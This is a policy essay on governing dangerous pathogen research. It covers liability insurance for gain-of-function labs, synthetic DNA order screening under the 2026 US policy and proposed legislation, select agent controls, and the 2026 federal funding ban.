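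A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that after *n* years of observation without an accident, the true yearly rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For Gryphon's 2,000 laboratory-years, that is 0.15%, close to Lipsitch and Inglesby's own estimate of 0.2%. This calculation assumes that someone would have noticed and reported each infection. However, workers with undetected infections go home as usual, and *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes laboratories' reports to the US National Institutes of Health as sporadic.

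Old records may also be a poor guide to future accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the amount of laboratory work and bring in hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. These groups are also the least likely to buy insurance.

Insurers already have models for natural pandemics and terrorism. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the government could subsidise a model for laboratory accidents if the cost deters insurers from building one. Gryphon's risk-benefit study took eight months and cost $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. An insurer that sold cover to 20 laboratories at $100,000 each would collect $2 million a year, so a study like that would be a large expense for such a small market.

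Better accident reports would help, but a premium that rises after each report gives laboratories a reason not to report accidents. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases, or leaving recent accidents out of a central assessment. Either measure would protect reporting, but premiums would then not reflect the most useful information about which laboratories are careless. A compromise would be to use pooled reports to set the price for a class of work, and inspections to set the price for each laboratory.

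### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers can reduce risk as well as pay for losses. They can inspect a laboratory, refuse to cover it until it fixes a problem, and charge less for a safer method. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* gives an early example from Philadelphia, where householders did not bear the full cost when their fires spread. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer there that encouraged building in brick and promoted better fire prevention. For pathogen research, the Global Priorities Project thinks an insurer might insist on the highest level of containment, or on "molecular biocontainment", which means altering a virus so that it spreads less easily among people.

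Insurance also reaches a laboratory that underestimates its own risk, because it has to pay the premium whatever it believes.

An insurer can reward safer work without knowing the absolute risk. Casagrande warned that results in ferrets cannot show how fast a strain would spread through a city, but he still compared types of research. A laboratory infection was about a tenth as likely in work on pandemic flu at biosafety level 3 as in work on seasonal flu at level 2. Of the changes to bird flu he studied, only making the virus more transmissible could greatly increase the risk to people from an accident. An insurer could use such comparisons to decide which projects deserve a discount and which need stricter conditions.

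But a cap limits the insurer's interest in safety as well as the laboratory's. If the insurer's loss is capped at $1 billion, the extra containment would save it only $90,000 a year in expected claims, so it would not insist on a $5 million system. It would ask for cheaper measures, such as better training. Someone would also have to check the insurer's reserves, because an insurer that could go bankrupt might profit every year until the disaster by selling cover it could never honour.

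Insurance can also make a laboratory less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues would counter this by making the laboratory pay a substantial first part of any claim.

An insurer needs some standard to measure a laboratory against before it can set conditions. At a meeting in London in June 2018, company representatives worried that there were no international standards for assessing and reducing the risks of experiments that could be misused. NTI thought insurers were unlikely to require safety measures as a condition of cover without such standards. NTI (2018) proposed that biologists and insurers agree on standards for different areas of research, and planned a working group on the subject for 2019.

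### How much the insurance market could pay

Roger Pielke, who has studied how governments use science in their decisions, asked some leaders of the reinsurance industry whether they could insure gain-of-function research. They said "sure", but only up to the point where a loss would threaten the insurers' own survival. His *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research* compares an estimated $16 trillion in economic damage from COVID-19 with the $638 billion of capital in the reinsurance market in 2022. That capital would have covered about 4% of the damage, leaving nothing for hurricanes and earthquakes.

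The $56 billion cap that would make the example laboratory install its containment is about 9% of that capital. A cap that high is conceivable, but insurers would have to commit an extraordinary sum to a single customer.

Pielke thinks some research would prove uninsurable, and that this would be a strong sign that nobody should do it. But insurers might refuse cover because 20 small customers are not worth the trouble, rather than because a pandemic would ruin them. They might also agree to cover a very dangerous project, since a low cap could make it cheap to insure. If an insurer refuses, regulators should ask why before they forbid the work.

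### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Insurers would not cover reactors, because the possible losses were enormous and they had little experience from which to estimate them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made a private nuclear industry insurable by combining compulsory cover with a limit on liability. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a law for dangerous research with some of the same features.

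The Act now has two main layers of coverage. Under limits that took effect in 2023 and 2024, a large nuclear power site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which they can pay in yearly instalments of about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

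The shared layer is the most attractive part for laboratories. If each laboratory had to help pay for accidents at the others, it would have a financial reason to care how the others worked. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies, in which a jointly owned insurer would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for safety research.

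But the scheme is also a subsidy. If the example laboratory had $15.5 billion of cover on nuclear terms, the expected claims would be $1.55 million a year, and the public would still bear more than 98% of the risk. The extra containment would reduce expected claims by about $1.4 million a year, so even a premium that matched expected claims exactly would not justify spending $5 million on it.

Many laboratories could not afford contributions as large as those the Price-Anderson Act requires of nuclear companies. Lipsitch and Inglesby mention 18 federally funded projects that the 2014 pause might have affected. If each had to contribute $158 million, the shared layer of insurance would total $2.8 billion. Nuclear companies sell electricity and can raise their contributions over several years. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues worry that the Act does not make them set this money aside in advance,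 which leaves the whole industry exposed to a single large accident.

They suggest catastrophe bonds as a safer way to raise the money. Investors would pay in at the start and receive interest, but lose some or all of their money if the disaster happened. The money would then be available when victims needed it, though investors would still have to supply enough. For an escape that might cost $1 trillion, the more useful part of the nuclear scheme is probably the mutual inspection it can encourage. A central charge would have to cover the risk above the cap.

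### When public money pays the bill

Most laboratories would pay the premium or charge out of public grants, and the public would also pay for any harm above an insurer's cap. A critic could reasonably ask what is gained by moving money from a research agency to a health agency. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that the public already subsidizes the risk by paying for disasters, and the charge only makes that subsidy visible. They would increase the overall life sciences budget so that research as a whole did not shrink.

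Whether this changes decisions depends on how the government returns the money. Without the extra containment, the example laboratory's project would carry a charge of $100 million a year. With it, the charge and the containment would together cost $15 million, leaving the funder $85 million more for other research. If the government returns the money through a general increase in the research budget, the funder still has that reason to choose the safer method. If it instead refunded each laboratory's charge, neither the laboratory nor the funder would care how large the charge was.

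The charge also leaves out the benefits that research brings to other people. When scientists rebuilt the 1918 flu virus, critics complained that the promised benefits were vague, but the scientists later argued that the work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic. Farquhar and colleagues reply that grant reviewers already weigh uncertain benefits against costs, and could do so here without pricing the benefits. This works well for choosing between two similar flu studies, but a reviewer deciding whether an experiment is worth another $100 million has to make the risk-benefit judgement that Gryphon could not quantify.

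Lipsitch and Inglesby would make that judgement easier by comparing a dangerous experiment with what the same money could achieve in safer flu research, vaccines or disease surveillance. Those alternatives may also produce unexpected discoveries, so the hope of a surprise is not in itself a reason to prefer the dangerous experiment. Caskey, Gribble and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories built a modelling toolkit with which funders can compare whole portfolios of research, including their risks, expected benefits and available safety measures.

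Politics could also distort the price. Opponents of a field might press for a high charge to close it down, while universities pressed for a low one. The Global Priorities Project paper predicts that competition would limit this under compulsory insurance, because a laboratory doing safe work should be able to find a cheap policy. Lawmakers could still inflate the premium by making laboratories liable for harms they did not cause. Competition can also push prices too low, since the insurer that most underestimates the risk will make the cheapest offer. Farquhar and colleagues think that experienced insurers know about this problem and allow for it, but that a government assessor would face no similar financial discipline.

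### Several companies, several countries

These proposals mostly assume that one laboratory runs the experiment and buys the policy. In October 2026, NTI returned to the subject and considered a harder case, in which an AI developer, a researcher and a laboratory share the work. It asked whose insurance would pay if the work harmed people in several countries, and called on insurers, lawyers and biosecurity experts to examine these questions together before an accident forced them to. Insurers may be reluctant to take part. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes the industry as pulling back from AI risks in general.

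A rule in one country could also push research into another, though Farquhar and colleagues expect many scientists to stay at leading laboratories even if the work there becomes more expensive. They suggest that major journals require proof of insurance before publishing certain kinds of research. A DNA supplier could ask for the same proof before filling an order. A journal's rule would affect scientists abroad who want recognition for their work, but not military laboratories or others that work in secret, which Pielke expects to remain outside any insurance agreement.

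## Synthetic DNA: monitoring tied to purchase

A company that sells made-to-order DNA knows the sequence and the buyer's name before the experiment starts, and it can refuse the order. Some suppliers have checked orders for more than twenty years, and this practice, called synthesis screening, is now the most developed control on anything biologists buy.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening by DNA companies to a few alarming episodes. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, announced that they had built infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA. The companies also wanted sensible rules in place before a disaster led to bad ones. They already disliked a 2004 law that made it a crime to make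 smallpox virus without permission, because it defined the virus as anything with more than 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine. In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening protocol.

### What happens to an order

Software that screens DNA orders reads both strands and also translates them into protein, because different DNA sequences can code for the same protein. Under the method the US health department recommended in 2010, the software finds the closest match among all publicly available sequences and flags the order if that match belongs to a pathogen or toxin on an official list. SecureDNA, a free tool, compares sequences in encrypted form, so that customers can keep their research secret and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences.

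Dangerous bacteria also have harmless genes. The health department's guidance covered every sequence, harmless or not, that is found only in a listed organism. A September 2024 White House framework covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The narrower definition spares many innocent customers, but it relies on scientists knowing what each gene does.

The supplier checks the customer's name against government lists of prohibited buyers and looks for warning signs, such as a stated purpose that does not fit the customer's job. If an order is flagged, a researcher with no university post or publications can offer references to show that it is legitimate.

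A specialist then reviews the flagged order and accepts it, asks for more information or rejects it. Specialists are expensive, and in 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing them with software that compared orders with a list of dangerous sequences. Critics thought this less effective than the screening many companies already did, and the two manufacturers dropped the plan within a few months.

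If the specialist still has doubts, the supplier refuses the order and can contact the FBI, whose field offices have weapons of mass destruction coordinators. Suppliers find it hard to contact the FBI because customers trust them with valuable, unpublished research.

Finally, the supplier keeps a record of the order and the checks. American guidance recommends keeping these records for eight years because that is how long prosecutors have to charge someone with possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

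### Why most alarms are false

Nearly everyone who orders DNA has an innocent purpose, so even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical year, suppliers receive 1,000,000 orders, 10 of them dangerous. The software catches 95% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.5 dangerous orders and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in a thousand is correct. The table shows how these results change if the software improves or a customer check follows it.

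| Check | Dangerous orders flagged | Harmless orders flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software as described | 9.5 | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| Software that catches 99% of dangerous orders | 9.9 | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,010 |
| Software that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless orders | 9.5 | 1,000 | About 1 in 106 |
| Software as described, then a customer check that clears 99% of harmless flags and, by mistake, 10% of dangerous ones | 8.6 | 100 | About 1 in 13 |

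The specialists' workload depends mostly on the number of false flags and hardly at all on how many dangerous orders are caught. Checking the customer reduces the workload most, because a flagged gene is less suspicious when it is going to a known vaccine laboratory. But it also lets through about one more of the ten dangerous orders.

If reviewing each software flag cost $50, suppliers would spend about $500,000 a year, which is 50 cents per order or roughly $53,000 for each dangerous order caught. That is small compared with the cost of a pandemic, but the suppliers pay it and get little in return. In comments to the health department in 2020, companies and other respondents said that screening was taking a growing share of the cost of short pieces of DNA, because synthesis had become much cheaper without a similar fall in the cost of experts.

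The minimum length screened also affects the workload. DNA and RNA are chains of units called nucleotides, and American guidance long focused on stretches of at least 200. Most respondents in 2020 wanted a minimum nearer 50. A lower minimum makes screening more thorough but covers many more orders, because much of the market is in short pieces. If the number of orders in the example rose to 5,000,000 and the software were no more accurate, specialists would have about 50,000 false flags to review.

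### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). The policy applies to everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient. These recipients will have to buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), and the machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

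To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service or program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test screening services, programs and suppliers by posing as a dishonest customer. The health department will publish the list of Adherent Suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

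The policy replaces the 2024 framework, which also made screening a condition of federal funding but relied mostly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under that framework, suppliers could choose commercial, open-source or in-house screening software (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
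| Proof of compliance | The supplier's own statement | NIST verifies the screener, and the government lists approved suppliers |
| Choice of software | The supplier's | Any screener that NIST has verified |
| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers and screeners both report |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Checks when the machine is sold | The machine must also refuse unauthorised jobs |

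The older framework had little chance to work. Its first requirements were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, and nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They took 18 months, and Epstein and colleagues found that some academic researchers were unsure in the meantime which guidance applied to them.

The rule for benchtop synthesizers is the largest technical change. A company that sells DNA sees every order, but the seller of a synthesizer may never learn what its customer makes with it. Under the new policy, the machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, so the checks continue after the sale. According to NTI, a machine may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified.

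The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, and the policy takes full effect in October 2027. A violation can then lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also makes compliance part of the government's decision to pay, so the False Claims Act can apply. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and a whistleblower who brings the case can keep part of the money recovered.

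No laboratory could pay damages for a pandemic, but these penalties could cost a university a great deal. If a university receives $200 million a year in federal life sciences grants, five years without them would cost it $1 billion. Even a 1% chance of that penalty is an expected loss of $10 million, probably far more than the university could save by using a cheaper supplier. Universities therefore have good reason to route all DNA purchases through one office. However, an agency may hesitate to shut down hundreds of blameless laboratories over a single order, and researchers who expect leniency will take the threat less seriously.

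### Two bills in Congress

The policy's main limit is that it depends on federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of US human pathogen research has no federal funding. The White House policy says that agencies should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI points out that it includes no way to achieve this. A later president could also revise the policy.

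In January 2026, the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which would cover the rest of the American market. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or synthesis machines, to people in the United States, whoever pays for the research. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them at least every two years. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals. A supplier that failed would lose its verified status if it did not fix the problem within a grace period.

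The bill would also set up a confidential system that lets suppliers detect suspicious patterns in orders spread across several companies. Government experts would help with ambiguous cases, and NIST would work on models that predict what an unfamiliar sequence does. To limit the burden, the bill would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record.

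A court could order an offender to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. A large manufacturer could afford those damages, but it would probably fear losing its verified status more, because nobody with federal funds could then buy from it.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, also has support from both parties. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists it as introduced on 31 August 2026 and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of synthesis in "interstate and foreign commerce". NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills into one that covers every supplier, reseller and machine maker, including their sales to foreign customers. The Senate bill would not cover an American company that sold only abroad.

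Neither bill had become law by mid-November. Both will lapse if they aren't enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, so NTI is aiming for a combined law early in the next Congress.

Many of the companies that would have to comply want such a law. In June 2026, the signers of an open letter asked Congress to make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists among them the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a law, because companies that screen carefully have to compete with others that save money by not doing so. A law would make all of them bear the cost.

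### Rules in other countries

Britain published guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of the year before. Under it, customers should tell suppliers when an order contains a sequence of concern, and suppliers should update each customer's details every 18 months and keep records of such orders for at least three years. The guidance is voluntary, and Britain has not tied it to research funding as the United States has.

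The European Commission proposed a much stronger law, the Biotech Act, in December 2025. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. A company with revenue of €100 million could be fined €5 million, several times the maximum in the Senate bill. Mehta and Hopkins expected the EU to adopt the law in 2027. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory, but it has stalled in a dispute over its rules for genetically modified organisms.

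China and India have large markets and no national screening policy. Some big Chinese suppliers, including BGI, belong to the IGSC and say they follow its protocol. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without publicising it.

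Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could achieve much of what a treaty would. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and a foreign supplier that wants their business has to meet American standards. They suggest this could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders. The estimate seems optimistic for the policy now in place, because a foreign supplier could run the required checks for federally funded Americans and skip them for everyone else. The supplier may find it simpler to use one system for all customers, but the American policy does not require this.

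### Gaps and costs

The share of research that a rule covers is also a poor guide to the share of danger it removes. An ordinary biologist chooses a supplier on price and reliability, while a malicious one has a reason to look for a supplier that does not screen orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

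Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and 90% of those would recognise a particular dangerous one. Then 72% of suppliers would refuse it and 28% would fill it. If a refusal had no other consequence, a buyer who kept trying new suppliers would eventually succeed. If the first refusal always led to an investigation that stopped the buyer, the chance of success would be 28%. Real investigations will be slower and less certain, but the example shows why reporting matters as much as refusing. Joshua and colleagues want better ways of passing warnings to the police, which they see as an increasingly important complement to refusals.

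The new policy also leaves out machines already in laboratories, because it applies only to newly sold synthesizers, as Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, notes. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* news story, reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require it. The number of unprotected machines should fall as they wear out, though that may take years. Joshua and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

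NIST may also lack the money to do its part. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening, but he warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and no assurance of funding. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funds. A 2023 order gave NIST and the Department of Homeland Security similar tasks, and neither had produced the required standards or tests when Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. NIST is better prepared now, and Mehta and Hopkins report encouraging results from its work on measuring what screening tools can detect. But if NIST verifies few screeners by October 2027, the government will have to choose between delaying the rule and leaving researchers with very few places to buy DNA.

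Tests have found gaps in screening, and developers have since narrowed some of them. Joshua and colleagues remain committed to screening but accept that technical change could make it less robust than they had hoped, in which case they say they would move their money elsewhere.

Gronvall objects more broadly that biologists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She thinks screening is necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Her objection is a strong argument against relying on screening alone, but screening can still be worth having if it closes an easy route and leaves harder ones open. Sentinel Bio has begun a programme on some of the other routes, starting with contract laboratories, automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens.

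Experts also disagree about how large the danger is. Epstein and colleagues describe one group that thinks screening requirements are largely for show, because universities and funders already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. Others think screening mainly protects the industry, whose market would suffer badly if someone used its products in an attack. A third group fears that AI will let many more people engineer a pandemic, and wants universal screening.

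The sceptics are probably right about most customers, but university oversight does not cover buyers with no university affiliation, and screening can be worthwhile even if it stops few attacks. Suppose one order in ten million is dangerous, a hundredth of the rate in the earlier example. Catching one would then cost about $5.3 million in specialists' time. If a pandemic would do $1 trillion of harm, that is worth spending as long as stopping the order has more than about a 1 in 190,000 chance of preventing a pandemic. That chance has to allow for the buyer obtaining the material some other way, which is why the sceptics' case and Gronvall's support each other.

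Small suppliers complain that a strict rule may drive them out of the market, because large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) answers that several screening programs are free and that many companies already screen voluntarily. Free software solves only part of the problem, because a specialist still has to review the orders it flags. At the rates in the example, a supplier with 10,000 orders a year would need a specialist for only about 100 flags, far too few to keep one busy. Mehta and Hopkins suggest a better answer, which is to encourage independent companies that screen for many suppliers.

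王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT supports the policy but expects it to greatly increase the workload of university biosafety staff. That workload should shrink somewhat once staff can consult the government's list of approved suppliers.

### How good a control point DNA is

Synthetic DNA gets mixed results on the five tests of a good control point. Whether dangerous work requires it depends on the pathogen. Someone who can obtain a natural sample may not need to buy any DNA. The control is strongest for pathogens that have to be built, such as a virus that has disappeared from nature or one whose genome exists only as a computer design.

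Screening services are a better target for inspection than DNA suppliers. There are more than 700 suppliers but far fewer screening services, and Mehta and Hopkins say that nearly all of the services are American. By testing a screener once, NIST can check part of the work of every supplier that uses it. However, an error in a popular screener would affect all of those suppliers, so their checks would not be independent.

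Benchtop synthesizers are the obvious substitute for an outside supplier. The new rule could make them almost as easy to monitor as suppliers, but only in places where it applies and for machines sold under it.

Software can often identify where a sequence comes from, but only the customer check can distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who orders the same gene. That check remains weak against insiders.

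The burden on ordinary users is light, since 99% of innocent orders in the example pass without human review. Most of the delay falls on people who study dangerous pathogens for good reasons and whose orders are repeatedly flagged. The Senate bill's faster review for established institutions would help them, but it would also reduce scrutiny of insiders there.

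## Funding and pathogen controls, and their cost to science

A scientist who already has a living sample of a pathogen doesn't need to order its DNA. The United States has controlled access to the most dangerous samples since 1997. It also uses research grants to limit what scientists do with pathogens, and those limits became much stricter in 2025 and 2026.

### Who may hold a dangerous pathogen

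In May 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. He had trained in microbiology and was associated with Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, and he used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The staff shipped the vials but became suspicious when he called to complain about the wait and described his plans. Police found the vials, unopened, in the glove compartment of his car. According to Morse's *Pathogen Security* (2015), no law at the time prohibited acquiring plague, and Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

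Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. At first only laboratories that shipped or received a listed agent had to register. After someone posted anthrax spores through the US mail in 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five, the FBI asked which laboratories held the strain. The government's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had simply kept its old stock had never had to register. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 closed this gap. The programme now works as follows:

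1. **Registration.** A laboratory registers with the health or agriculture department before it possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent.
2. **Vetting.** It submits the names and fingerprints of everyone who needs access, and the Justice Department checks them. The law excludes several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives and users of illegal drugs.
3. **Inspection.** Officials visit the laboratory to check its safety and security.
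4. **Tracking.** Officials approve each shipment, and laboratories report any theft, loss or release.
5. **Punishment.** Anyone who knowingly holds a biological agent that research or another peaceful purpose does not justify can go to prison for up to ten years.

At the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people had approval. Thirteen agents, including those that cause smallpox, Ebola and anthrax, carry extra requirements, such as three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and ongoing checks on staff. An insider with a clean record would pass the basic vetting, and the government added these requirements partly because investigators traced the anthrax used in the 2001 attacks to a federal laboratory.

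It is hard to tell how much danger the programme prevents. Morse reports that laboratories filed 88 loss reports and no theft reports between 2004 and 2010. Investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 transfers, a shipment that a courier company had apparently destroyed. But a thief could take a drop of a bacterial culture and grow more, and nothing would appear to be missing. Many listed agents also occur in nature, where a person with some training could collect them, so the control is strongest for agents that are hard to find there, such as smallpox virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the programme's rules for synthetic viral DNA cover only whole genomes, so the control is weak against someone who assembles a virus from pieces.

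### From a pause to a prohibition

Grants are a useful place to control experiments that make a legally held pathogen more dangerous. A funder sees what a scientist plans to do with the pathogen, while a culture collection may see only a request for a sample.

In October 2014, the United States paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a special review for proposals likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. A policy issued in May 2024 would have sent more experiments to review. Marc Lipsitch, whose risk estimates for flu research Fouchier had disputed, gave it an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the risky projects.

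Universities had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy.

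The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then had to decide which projects to stop. Staff at its infectious-disease institute listed projects that might meet the order's definition, then removed those they judged did not meet it. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH's leaders overruled them and ordered the full list. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the more than 40 that NIH suspended. NIH's deputy director flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

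The new policy missed its September 2025 deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH and wanted tighter rules, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

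- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating a mirror organism;
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

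Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses for an important farm product.

"Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research is work that could produce one of the seven outcomes and have such consequences. Agencies may fund it only after an outside review to ensure it does not meet the definition of the banned kind. The policy excludes outcomes that experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

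Earlier policies focused on listed agents or on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The new policy covers any biological agent, including altered microbes that nobody thought to list. But routine experiments could now fall under the definition too. For example, researchers may grow tuberculosis bacteria with a drug and study the surviving mutants to learn how the drug works. Those mutants are resistant to treatment, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the experiment is prohibited then depends on whether the mutants could seriously harm society, and reasonable experts could disagree about that.

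The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", such as China, and requires funders to check safety standards elsewhere abroad. It prohibits purely computational work only if a foreign entity of concern takes part.

### Who decides, and what violators lose

The first decision belongs to the scientist who wants the money.

| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
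|---|---|---|
| Before applying | The lead scientist | States in writing whether the project meets either definition |
| Before applying | The institution | Certifies the statement; a committee of at least five experts helps assess any project that may qualify |
| Application | The funding agency | Checks the statements and looks for risky projects that the scientist missed |
| Outside review | A single government review body | Recommends a decision, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for national security |
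| During the work | The scientist and the committee | Keep checking; if the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist stops and reports it within 24 hours |

The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not risky. Its members must have no conflicts of interest. It advises the funding agency, which makes the final decision.

A violator can lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. As under the November policy on DNA purchases, officials can count one scientist's violation against the whole institution, and a false statement can lead to a claim for triple damages. Scientists can also face penalties for failing to recognise that an experiment has become dangerous. If officials applied this rule strictly, it would resemble strict liability, because a careful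 scientist could lose funding over an honest mistake that hurt nobody.

The policy gave funding agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue detailed guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and review system are in place.

### NIH's draft biosafety rules

NIH has separately proposed to replace the safety guidelines for recombinant DNA that followed the Asilomar meeting. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, would extend its oversight from genetically engineered material to biohazards in general, including natural pathogens and toxins. The rules would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, even if someone else paid for the project.

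Each institution would have to promise in writing to comply, and NIH would have to approve that promise every four years. According to an NIH comparison (2026), institutions would report every incident at the two highest containment levels and any confirmed or potential laboratory infection. Insurers and risk assessors have lacked reliable accident records, so complete reporting could help them more than the policy's other provisions. The public comment period closed on 19 October. The rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

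### What the select agent laws cost

The best-known measurement of how much such controls hinder science is a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It compared research on two select agents, anthrax and Ebola, before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not a select agent. They divided the number of research papers by the funding recorded in two databases of federal grants. The last three columns below convert their results, as Morse reports them, into an average cost per paper.

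| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before | Papers per $1 million, after | Cost per paper, before | Cost per paper, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

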